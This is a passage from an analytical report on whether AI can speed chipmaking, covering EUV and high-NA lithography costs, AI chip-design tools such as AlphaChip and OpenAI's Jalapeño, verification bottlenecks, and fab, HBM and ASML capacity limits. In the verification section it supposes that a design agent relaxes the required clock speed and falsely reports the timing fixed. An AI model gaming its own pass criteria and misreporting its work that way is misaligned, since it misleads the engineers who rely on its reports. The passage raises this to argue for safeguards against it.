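| Change | Mask computation | Finished wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 72,000 |
| Masks computed ten times faster | 3 days | 72,000 |
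| 50% more throughput on 10 machines | 30 days | 90,000 |
| 50% more throughput on all 20 machines | 30 days | 108,000 |

Faster mask computation brings the new chip forward by 27 days. If price-performance improves 49% a year, that is a gain of about 3%. A fab that revises its masks several times while developing a process could save 27 days each time, unless its engineers have other useful work to do while they wait. But lithography machines would still print the same number of wafers per hour, and mask shops would still need days to make each mask.

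The stronger source raises the throughput of each machine that gets it. TechSpot notes that the advance is compatible with ASML's existing hardware architecture, but that does not establish that fabs can upgrade machines they already own. Fabs need enough etching and deposition equipment to keep up, or the extra exposed wafers will wait in a queue. The number of machines ASML can build also limits output.

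Better masks can still raise output indirectly. If they let a fab print a layer in one exposure instead of two, the wafer spends less time in the EUV machines. Reducing the exposures per wafer from 20 to 18 would raise the invented fab's output from 72,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose their test layers because printing such fine lines in one exposure avoids the cost of several. Their study does not show how many exposures better masks would save across a whole chip.

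### High-numerical-aperture EUV

High-NA machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the finest printable lines 40% narrower. Transistors could then be about 2.8 times as dense, although real chips would gain less because other parts don't shrink as easily. At the same wavelength, the larger aperture also reduces the range of usable focus by a factor of about 2.8, so the extra correction that GPUs make practical matters more.

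High-NA EUV lithography had just entered production by September 2026. In July, *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026) reported that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume processor made with it. Intel uses it for selected layers of its Panther Lake processors. The company had processed more than a million wafers on high-NA machines, including those for tool testing and research, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026).

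凤凰网's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026) reports figures that ASML gave for all its customers at a trade show in Taiwan. Four customers were running 10 high-NA machines, which had exposed 1.35 million wafers, and ASML was shipping or installing three more. The latest model handles 135 wafers an hour and should eventually exceed 180. The machines were available 84% of the time, and ASML aimed for 90% by the end of the year. At 135 wafers an hour and 84% availability, ten machines could expose 1.35 million wafers in about 50 days, so high-NA is still far from routine use.

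Cost will largely decide how fast it spreads, as Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, argues. A rough comparison divides the price of a machine by the wafers it can expose in an hour. Using SemiAnalysis' $225 million for a standard machine and the commonly quoted $380 million for a high-NA one gives:

| Way of printing one layer | Machine price per hourly wafer of capacity |
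|---|---|
| One standard EUV exposure | $1.0 million |
| Two standard exposures | $2.0 million |
| Three standard exposures | $3.1 million |
| One high-NA exposure, 135 wafers an hour | $2.8 million |
| One high-NA exposure, 180 wafers an hour | $2.1 million |

At its current speed, a high-NA machine is cheaper where it replaces three exposures but not where it replaces two. Each avoided exposure also saves a mask and often some etching and deposition, so the break-even point is somewhat more favourable to high-NA. But if standard machines reach 330 wafers an hour at the same price, two exposures will cost only $1.4 million on this measure. The stronger source could therefore delay the switch to high-NA unless high-NA machines also get faster.

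High-NA optics also shrink the pattern more in one direction than in the other, so a standard mask covers only half the usual field, about 430 mm². An 800 mm² AI die would need two precisely aligned exposures for each high-NA layer, unless designers split it into smaller dies. Larger masks would solve this, but ASML does not plan to introduce them until 2033. It expects them to make the machines 40% more productive, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026).

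High-NA could change the slope if it made density rise, or cost fall, faster than at earlier nodes. EUV's record gives little reason to expect this. The industry planned to introduce EUV around 2010, but weak light sources delayed it by almost a decade, as Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000 watt EUV source power* recounts. The wafer-price estimates above imply that the cost per transistor fell about 11% a year between 2018 and 2022, as EUV spread from the 7 nm to the 3 nm generation, compared with 18% a year between 90 nm and 28 nm. EUV probably kept transistors shrinking without restoring the old rate of cost reduction, and high-NA seems likely to do the same.

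### New light sources

Several startups want to replace the tin plasma or the whole exposure machine. xLight is developing a free-electron laser, which uses a particle accelerator to produce EUV light directly. One such source would supply twenty or more exposure machines (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*). The US Department of Commerce plans to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which was seeking another $350 million in June 2026. In 2025, the company expected its prototype to operate in 2028. ASML has given xLight some basic support, but in September 2026 it decided to stay with tin plasma for its own machines (Shilov, 2026, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*).

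Substrate, a company in San Francisco, wants to use X-rays from a particle accelerator to print chips and compete with ASML and TSMC. It had raised $100 million by late 2025 but had no product for sale (Hutcheson, 2025, *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*). Tau Systems and Inversion Semiconductor are also working on accelerator-based X-ray sources. None of these companies has publicly shown a machine that prints wafers in volume.

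X-rays diffract less than EUV light because their wavelength is shorter, but each photon carries more energy, so the same dose contains fewer photons. At a wavelength of 1 nm, a dose contains about one-thirteenth as many photons as it would with EUV, and random variation is about 3.7 times as large if the resist absorbs the same share. A higher dose would reduce the variation but slow the machine or require more power. X-ray lithography also needs suitable resists, masks and stages.

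A cheaper light source would not save much by itself. Spread over five years, a $225 million EUV machine costs $45 million a year, or about $1,400 for each of the 32,500 wafers in the estimate above. Even a free machine would therefore make a $20,000 wafer only 7% cheaper. To change the slope of the learning curve, a new technology would have to print finer patterns in fewer steps and keep doing so at later nodes.

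AI might speed up the development of such a technology by simulating designs faster. It is hard to judge how much time this could save, because many problems appear only in a working machine. ASML's light sources took eight years to go from one watt, in a prototype released in 2010, to the 250 watts that volume production needed.

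## Automated chip design

Until tape-out, a chip exists only as computer files. An AI system can repeatedly change and test a design without waiting for wafers or exposure machines, so design should be the easiest part of chipmaking to automate. Engineers already do nearly all design work with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, earn more than 90% of EDA revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview of AI in chip design.

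### What AI does at each step

Design starts with the architecture. Engineers compare options by running typical workloads on a simulated chip. OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño, the chip it developed with Broadcom, predicts speed to within 5% of the real hardware, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). AI can write software for many candidate architectures and compare the results. There are few public examples of AI choosing the architecture, and OpenAI attributes Jalapeño's architecture mainly to its staff's knowledge of language models.

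Engineers then describe the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each clock tick. Language models write RTL much as they write software. Siemens, for example, sells an agent that writes it from a plain-English description.

Verification checks that the RTL does what the specification requires. Engineers simulate the circuit on test inputs, prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur, and run real software on hardware that emulates the whole chip. AI writes tests, looks for cases the tests missed, and traces failures to their causes.

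The next stage is physical design, in which software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates (synthesis), places the gates on the die, and routes the wires between them. AI searches for better tool settings and gate positions. Feedback is slow because a change that looks good after synthesis often turns out worse after layout, and it can take days to find out.

In the final checks, called sign-off, engineers confirm that signals arrive on time, that the power supply is adequate and that the fab can print every shape. AI can suggest repairs, but established software still determines whether a design passes. OpenAI used standard EDA tools for Jalapeño's sign-off. Missed mistakes can delay a chip by months and require a new tape-out costing more than $10 million.

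Writing and verifying RTL takes 12 to 14 months of a roughly two-year design cycle for a complex chip, according to an expert cited by 虎嗅网. AI that improved only the layout would therefore leave at least half of the schedule unchanged.

### Layout search and the AlphaChip dispute

Layout was the first step where AI reached commercial use. An engineer who runs a layout tool has to choose many settings that affect one another. Synopsys' DSO.ai, launched in 2020, runs the tool many times in parallel, learns which combinations work well and tries new ones. Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had used it in 100 tape-outs. It said some had more than tripled their productivity and some had cut power use by up to 25%. Those are the seller's best cases, and the size of such gains depends on how well the customer's engineers had chosen the settings.

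Google's AlphaChip chooses positions directly. A block of a chip can contain hundreds of macros, mostly memories, which are far larger than ordinary gates and restrict where everything else can go. AlphaChip places them one at a time on a grid. After the last one, a fast program positions the gates roughly and scores the result:

**reward = −(wire length + λ · congestion + γ · density)**

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the gates are packed, and the weights λ and γ set how much each matters. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to gradually make the choices that led to good scores more likely. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of Google's engineers on power, performance and area, while the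 engineers needed months.

Other researchers could not reproduce this advantage. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the method from Google's released code. In their tests, it usually did worse than a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. They also found that Google's code used rough starting positions that another commercial tool had calculated. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued that the original study used weak comparisons and withheld data needed to check it.

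Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on earlier blocks before it starts a new one. They said the critics had also used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on older process nodes. They reported that AlphaChip did just as well without the starting positions. *Nature* reviewed the original AlphaChip paper after publication, left it standing and printed an addendum in 2024.

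Both sets of results could be right. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 blocks from its own TPUs, which outsiders don't have, and a company that designs a series of similar chips has many earlier designs to train on. Without this pre-training, AlphaChip may do no better than older methods. Google reports that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one TPU generation, with wires 3.2% shorter than its engineers achieved, and 25 blocks in a later generation, Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter. Shorter wires reduce power use and signal delay, but a 6% reduction is small next to the difference between two chip generations. Members of the AlphaChip team have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which investors valued at $4 billion in January 2026.

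### Rewriting circuits

AI can also improve the circuits themselves. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. DeepMind noted that the synthesis software had independently found the same saving later in the design flow, so the final chip would probably have had it anyway, but AlphaEvolve made the change earlier and in code that engineers could read.

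OpenAI's results are more substantial. At the Hot Chips industry conference in August 2026, it said AI had cut the area of two kinds of arithmetic unit in Jalapeño by 8% and 10%. In November, it gave more detail on these circuits and reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved several designs for RISC-V cores, which are processors that follow an open standard. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026) puts the saving in Jalapeño's arithmetic units at about 10–13%. It also reports that work with AMD improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% in AMD's main GPU design, and that AMD included some of the changes in designs it sent for manufacture.

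Experienced designers had already tuned these circuits. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models found changes that would have taken designers weeks, and that he spoke of "massive area reductions". A reduction of around 10% is smaller than "massive" implies, but it is valuable in a part that the chip repeats many times.

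### Design agents and their speed-ups

All three EDA companies now sell agents that carry out several steps of design on their own:

- **Synopsys** introduced Autopilot in September 2026, with seven specialised agents. It planned general availability by the end of the year, according to Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.
- **Cadence** offers ChipStack, which works on RTL and verification.
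- **Siemens** released its Questa One Agentic Toolkit in February 2026. Engineers can use it through general coding agents such as Claude Code.

Synopsys (2026) also announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate Synopsys' software as an expert would. An engineer will set a goal, and agents will run the tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat until they have a verified result for the engineer to review (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*). The three companies mean different things by "autonomous", but their agents "all answer to older tools" (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). The speed of those tools therefore limits the agents. If a simulation takes two days, an agent can start it and read the output without delay, but it still has to wait two days for the simulation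 to finish.

Synopsys reports reaching validated RTL up to 50 times faster in one workflow. Cadence reports up to 10 times the productivity on selected tasks and one validation loop that shrank from five weeks to under a day. None of these vendor figures covers a whole chip project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) collects the figures and warns against comparing or multiplying them, because each covers a different task with a different baseline.

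The best evidence on everyday use is the 2026 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the survey's 604 participants used AI or machine learning in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, data quality, and trust, not cost. The 82.8% overstates the use of agents because the survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning methods.

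### How long Jalapeño took

Jalapeño is the measured case closest to a whole project. Shan and colleagues count 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, so OpenAI's nine-month count must have started around February 2025. The roughly seven months in between probably went on hiring, early planning and choosing an approach. A company that already has a chip team can skip the hiring, but it still has to decide what to build.

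Both timelines end before any chip is made. OpenAI's summary described the nine months as running "from design to production", but they end at tape-out, when manufacturing is only starting.

| Event | Date | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| Initial design begins | about February 2025 | 7 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| First planned deployment | end of 2026 | about 29 |
| Most of the first production run | end of 2027 | about 41 |

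OpenAI will therefore have taken 13 months to go from tape-out to first deployment, and about two years to reach most of its output. Its data centres may receive a revised version of the chip, B0, instead of the November 2025 original, A0. B0 was in the fab by August 2026 and does about 25% more computing per watt.

*'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in half the usual time. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits its models with exploring implementations, shortening design, measurement and verification loops, and optimising arithmetic circuits. But Broadcom's reusable circuits probably saved time too, and Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, pragmatic choices and an exceptionally strong team. Not having to support older software or train models also simplified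 the work. However, OpenAI designed the chip in 2025 with models that are now well out of date, so current models might have contributed more.

### How good the chip is

OpenAI tested A0 on InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures the whole process of answering language model requests. Across three open-weight models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput, and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's lab but did not run the full set of tests. The benchmark uses single requests of fixed length, which are easier to optimise for than the long, many-step sessions of AI agents.

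Blackwell is also a generation older. Nvidia's Rubin is the fairer comparison because it uses the same process node and generation of memory as Jalapeño. On one die of similar size, Jalapeño B0 performs 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and Rubin 17.5 quadrillion. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and each Rubin die at 900–1,150 watts, which gives about 19 trillion operations per second per watt for Jalapeño and 15 to 19 trillion for Rubin.

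On paper, Jalapeño is about as efficient as Rubin and gets 23% less computing out of each die. In practice, its output per megawatt exceeded the best public Rubin results, even though those used speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, and Jalapeño did not. Output per dollar was about the same. Shan and colleagues attribute the advantage largely to a simpler memory system, in which each group of cores works mainly with its own slice of HBM and the chip uses less energy moving data.

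Much of the later progress came from software. OpenAI used the coding agent Codex to get three models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months, although it had not planned to run them on that chip. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If those parts took half of the running time, the whole model would run about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* still describes the software's maturity as a weak point.

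### Why verification limits the gain

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to speed up a buffer that passes data between two parts of a chip. The slow part is the signal that indicates to the sender whether the buffer has room. The agent delays that signal by one clock tick, which fixes the timing, and the test it writes passes. But if the receiver stops, the sender keeps sending for an extra tick, and the buffer accepts data that it has nowhere to store. A test that never makes the receiver stop will miss this error.

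Wang uses an example like this to show why writing code faster does not mean designing chips faster. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can write both the circuit and its tests from the same misunderstanding, and a second model that checks them may make the same mistake. An agent might even relax the required clock speed and report that it had fixed the timing. Wang therefore proposes that design agents should not be able to change the tests or requirements that decide whether their work passes.

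Checking also takes much longer than writing. In one of Wang's examples, writing a change takes 20% of the time, reviewing it 10% and checking it 70%. AI that writes 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.23 times as fast, because the other steps take as long as before. The same problem limited the gains from Nvidia's mask software. If three-quarters of the earlier checks also remained valid and keeping track of them took little time, the process would be about three times as fast. But it is hard to know which checks remain valid, because a one-line change to a signal that reaches many parts of the chip can alter the layout everywhere.

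Wang then applies the idea to a whole chip. The shares and speed-ups in the central scenario are assumptions, not measurements:

| Stage | Share of original time | Assumed speed-up | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 4 | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16.0% |
| Fabrication, assembly and production tests | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
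| Testing the finished design | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| Added record-keeping | – | – | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | 1.47 | 68.0% |

Wang's cautious and optimistic scenarios give speed-ups of 1.16 and 2.0. If verification got no faster and everything else stayed as in the table, the speed-up would fall from 1.47 to 1.17. If AI did the first three stages instantly but didn't speed up the last two, the whole project would be only three times as fast.

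#### Fewer chips work the first time

Industry surveys suggest that verification is getting harder. The 2024 survey that Wang cites found that 75% of chip projects ran late and 14% achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough to produce. That success rate was the lowest in two decades, according to Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*. The rate had been 33% in 2016. By 2026 it had fallen to 5%, and the great majority of projects needed several versions, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* found that most projects still ran late and that verification took about half of project time.

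The survey used the same recruitment method in 2024 and 2026, so those two years are comparable, but comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. It had 320 participants from chip projects, so a 5% success rate represents only about 16 of them, but the drop from 14% is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The mix of projects may explain part of the drop, since many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the drop is especially steep among companies that used to buy their chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies.

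Wide use of AI thus coincided with worse results. This is weak evidence that AI is failing, because many of these projects began before today's agents existed, but it does suggest that faster tools have not yet solved verification. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a finished chip can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and the software starts normally on an emulator. Agents that check blocks one at a time will miss such failures.

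### A worked design cycle

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and another 15 to fabricate, test and ramp to volume. Those 15 months include one six-month revision, in which engineers find the faults, change the masks and wait for new wafers.

| Case | Design | After tape-out | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 months | 15 months | 39 months | 1.0 |
| Design cut to 9 months | 9 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 |
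| Same, with a second revision | 9 | 21 | 30 | 1.3 |
| Same, with no revision | 9 | 9 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Instant design, one revision | 0 | 15 | 15 | 2.6 |

Cutting design time by a factor of 2.7 makes the whole cycle 1.6 times as fast, but much of that gain disappears if the rush lets one more error through. Better verification is therefore very valuable even if it doesn't shorten the design stage, since avoiding one revision saves as much time as cutting design from nine months to three. Jalapeño's schedule suggests that reaching high volume 15 months after tape-out is optimistic, in which case faster design would help even less.

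### Cheaper design, more frequent chips and better chips

The time saved can affect the supply of computing power in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

Cheaper design lowers the cost per chip, but only slightly for the leading products. If a design costs $500 million and the company sells two million chips at $30,000 each, design accounts for $250 of the price, and halving it would save buyers 0.4%. For a specialised chip with the same design cost that sells 20,000 units, design would cost $25,000 per chip, and halving it would save $12,500. Cheaper design would therefore mostly increase the variety of chips. More companies could afford chips for their own workloads, although newcomers currently have the most trouble getting their chips to work.

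Shorter design cycles would change the slope of improvement only if companies also released chips more often and each chip still improved as much as before. If a company finished one chip before starting the next and each was three times as good as the last, going from 39 months to 24 would permanently raise annual improvement from 40% to 73%. But large chipmakers overlap their projects. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, though each takes longer than that to develop, and OpenAI was already working on its second and third chips before it had deployed the first. If such a company saves 15 months of design but keeps the same release schedule, each chip can include ideas that are 15 months newer. At the recent 49% annual growth in price-performance, this is a one-time gain of at most a factor of 1.6. The actual gain would be smaller because new nodes and new memory arrive on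 their own schedules.

Better chip designs would increase the compute from each wafer even if design took as long as it does now. As a rough estimate based on measured circuit savings, if arithmetic units fill 40% of a die and AI makes them 10% smaller, designers can shrink the die by 4% and get about 4% more dies from each wafer. Or they can use the space for 11% more arithmetic units, if memory can supply data fast enough. At the current growth rate of 49% a year, these gains equal one to three months of progress. An additional 11% gain every year would raise annual growth to 65%, but that is unlikely to last because each round would start from circuits that AI had already optimised.

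Architecture has more room for improvement. Jalapeño shows that a new memory system can let a chip do more useful work at about the same peak efficiency. But such gains also run out, since no chip can use more than 100% of its arithmetic units.

Nvidia's Dally still expects a 10-fold gain from better design, which is a rough measure of how much improvement remains. If all of it carried over to price-performance, it would equal about six years of progress at 49% a year. If AI found it in half the time, price-performance would grow about 2.2-fold a year for three years. After that, progress would need new nodes or architectures that Dally did not count, until chips approached the physical limits on their efficiency.

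## Limits set by factories, machines, memory and packaging

A better design gets more computing out of each wafer but leaves the number of wafers unchanged. Chipmakers increase that number by building fabs and filling them with machines. The extra dies are useful only if memory makers and packaging plants expand too. All of this expansion takes months or years of physical work.

### How long new capacity takes

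Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a fab takes two to three years to build. A data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. Fabs take longer partly because of their clean rooms, where ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds to keep particles off the wafers.

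The fab then needs machines. The engineer who doubted that simulation could replace wafer runs, and who works at a Samsung fab in the United States, estimates the lead time for an EUV machine at 12–18 months. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there. The engineer estimates that assembly takes four to five months, and that assembly and installation together take seven to nine.

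A chipmaker that starts building a fab in January 2027 and finishes in two years would have a clean room in January 2029. Installing the EUV machines would take three or four more months, and the first wafers would take another five to seven months to become finished chips. The fab would ship its first chips in late 2029, probably with poor yields.

### Packaging, then memory, then wafers

Output of AI chips is limited by whichever component runs out first. To identify that component for 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went into chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It worked back from chip sales to components and adjusted for production delays. Fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, so chips shipped in 2025 used wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

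| Component | World supply for 2025 chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| HBM | about $32 billion | over 90% |
| Logic at 3–5 nm | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |

Buyers who already use a share s of the supply can increase their purchases by at most a factor of 1/s by outbidding everyone else. Packaging and HBM were hard limits in 2025 because AI companies already used about 90% of the supply and could buy at most 11% more, so any further growth in AI chips had to wait for new capacity. Logic was a softer limit because they used only about 12% and could take wafers from makers of phones and PCs, which left room for more than eight times as much. Epoch AI inferred chip sales from company revenue and estimated the yields, but errors in those figures could hardly explain the gap between 90% and 12%.

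Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and it eased quickly. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. Patel notes that joining chips together is much simpler than making them.

Memory then became the tightest constraint. US export controls had closed the Chinese market, where Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024. This freed more HBM for American designers, but their new chips used it up. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all the HBM in the world, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, and for the EUV machines those lines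 need.

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so they were slow to respond when prices rose. Patel says they started building again only three to six months later, so no significant new fabs will be ready before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, they have nowhere to put more machines. Micron, the third HBM maker besides SK Hynix and Samsung, got around this by buying an existing fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older chips.

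Logic wafers became harder to get in 2026, as new AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin moved to 3 nm. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Patel expects clean rooms to be the main bottleneck in fabs in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029.

### How many EUV machines a gigawatt needs

Patel estimated how many wafers are needed to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin chips, counting the power the servers draw but not cooling or transmission losses. The totals include memory and supporting chips.

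| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic and DRAM | 6,000 and 170,000 | about 5 on average | 0.9 million |
| All | 231,000 | | 2.0 million |

Patel gave the total of 2 million, and the second row is what remains after subtracting the 3 nm wafers. Memory accounts for nearly all of that row, so it uses more than 40% of the EUV exposures.

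A machine that processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year:

**machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4**

Patel rounds this to 3.5. The figure of 75 wafers an hour is a third of the rated speed of ASML's current machines, but it fits SemiAnalysis' earlier estimate of fewer than four finished wafers an hour at 20 exposures each. Both figures come from the same firm, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

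Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030 would bring the total to roughly 700. Each gigawatt of AI chips per year takes about 3.5 machines, so if all 700 worked on AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year, about ten times what Patel expects the industry to add in 2026. Patel does not expect AI to get all the machines. Sam Altman's stated goal for OpenAI, a gigawatt a week, would require about a quarter of them.

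The 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic look high. A Rubin processor die uses about 1,000 watts, and the rest of the server and network might add 600. A gigawatt would then need about 625,000 dies. With 60 dies on a wafer and a 70% yield, they would come from about 15,000 wafers. Processors for general computing and network chips also use 3 nm, but they would have to take nearly three times as many wafers as the AI processors to reach 55,000. Lower yields could explain part of the difference. The answer changes a lot with this and other assumptions:

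| Assumption | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 3.5 | 200 |
| Half as many 3 nm wafers per gigawatt | 2.5 | 275 |
| Half as many exposures for memory | 2.7 | 260 |
| Every machine 50% faster | 2.3 | 300 |
| 40% of machines make other products | 3.5 | 120 |

A gigawatt of Rubin capacity costs about $50 billion, while 3.5 EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion and last for many years. Even if ASML doubled its prices, it would barely affect AI companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly concludes for the whole supply chain that when an input makes up a small part of the final cost, the danger is losing the supply, not paying more for it. Akimitsu measures concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares in percent, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000. Leading-edge lithography scores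 10,000 and advanced packaging 8,100, compared with 4,174 for HBM and 1,410 for cloud computing.

### ASML's plans

Patel attributes ASML's limited output to the complexity of its EUV machines and to caution in the chip industry. Price is not the limit, because ASML could charge more. The four main parts of each machine are all complicated. They are the light source, the optics, and the two moving stages that hold the mask and the wafer, and thousands of suppliers contribute to them. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, so 65 machines need nearly 1,200. Patel guesses that Zeiss, which makes the optics, has fewer than a thousand people on this work. Chip companies also remember past busts, and each company in the supply chain plans for somewhat less growth than its customers want.

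ASML's recent expansion plans suggest that caution explains much of the limit on EUV machine supply. ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In March, Patel had expected 80 machines in 2027 and just over 100 by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion.

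By October, ASML no longer expected these increases to meet demand and was looking for ways to go beyond 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. The expansion announced in July does not require ASML to add clean rooms of its own, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of ASML's investor call.

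These are capacity plans, and actual shipments may differ. ASML reported selling 67, 86 and 113 new lithography machines in the first three quarters of 2026, but those totals include older types as well as EUV, so they do not show how many EUV machines it shipped.

If ASML made 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the world would have 730–780 by the end of 2030, enough for 210–220 gigawatts a year on Patel's assumptions. If output instead kept growing 30% a year, there would be 840–890, enough for 240–250 gigawatts a year. In the second case, ASML would be making about 70% more machines a year by 2030, but the world's total would be only about 15% higher because most of the machines would have been made in earlier years. Faster production at ASML therefore takes years to have much effect on the supply of chips.

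### A fab engineer's estimate of what AI could add

In the online post, the Samsung engineer applies the 20–30% estimate to leading-edge fabs. SEMI projects that capacity at 7 nm and below will grow 14% a year. The engineer expects 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two to three years if AI does all digital office work at ten times human speed.

| Growth rate | Capacity after 3 years | Capacity after 5 years |
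|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 1.48 times today's | 1.93 times |
| 16.8% a year | 1.59 | 2.17 |
| 18.2% a year | 1.65 | 2.31 |

Even if the higher rate lasted five years, the fabs would have only 13–20% more capacity than without AI.

The engineer expects AI to help with yield analysis, factory planning, process engineering and the training of technicians. But four things would still take time:

- ASML and its suppliers have to make and test precision parts, and AI that does the design and planning cannot make the parts.
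- Fabs have to run real wafers to get a new process working.
- Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow faults appear.
- Building a fab takes 18 to 38 months depending on the country, and better scheduling would save only three to six of them.

The engineer thinks humanoid robots would not change the estimate much. Purpose-built machines already move the wafers and run the process, so robots would mainly do repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, and fabs would spend months testing robots before trusting them. Perfect robots might raise output by less than 1%. Technicians are in short supply, but training takes two months to two years, so money can fix the shortage fairly quickly.

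The engineer was 70–80% confident about the bottlenecks but called the 20–30% figure a guess. The post lists the constraints but does not calculate the figure from them. It also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure matches what ASML reported for 2026. The quarterly figure is close to ASML's first-quarter sales of all types of lithography machines.

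The saving in construction time provides a rough check on the engineer's estimate. If every fab opened three to six months sooner while capacity was growing 14% a year, capacity at any given date would be 3–7% higher. This one-time gain is somewhat smaller than the 8–11% that the engineer's growth rates imply after three years, but other savings could make up the difference, so the estimate is at least plausible for that period.

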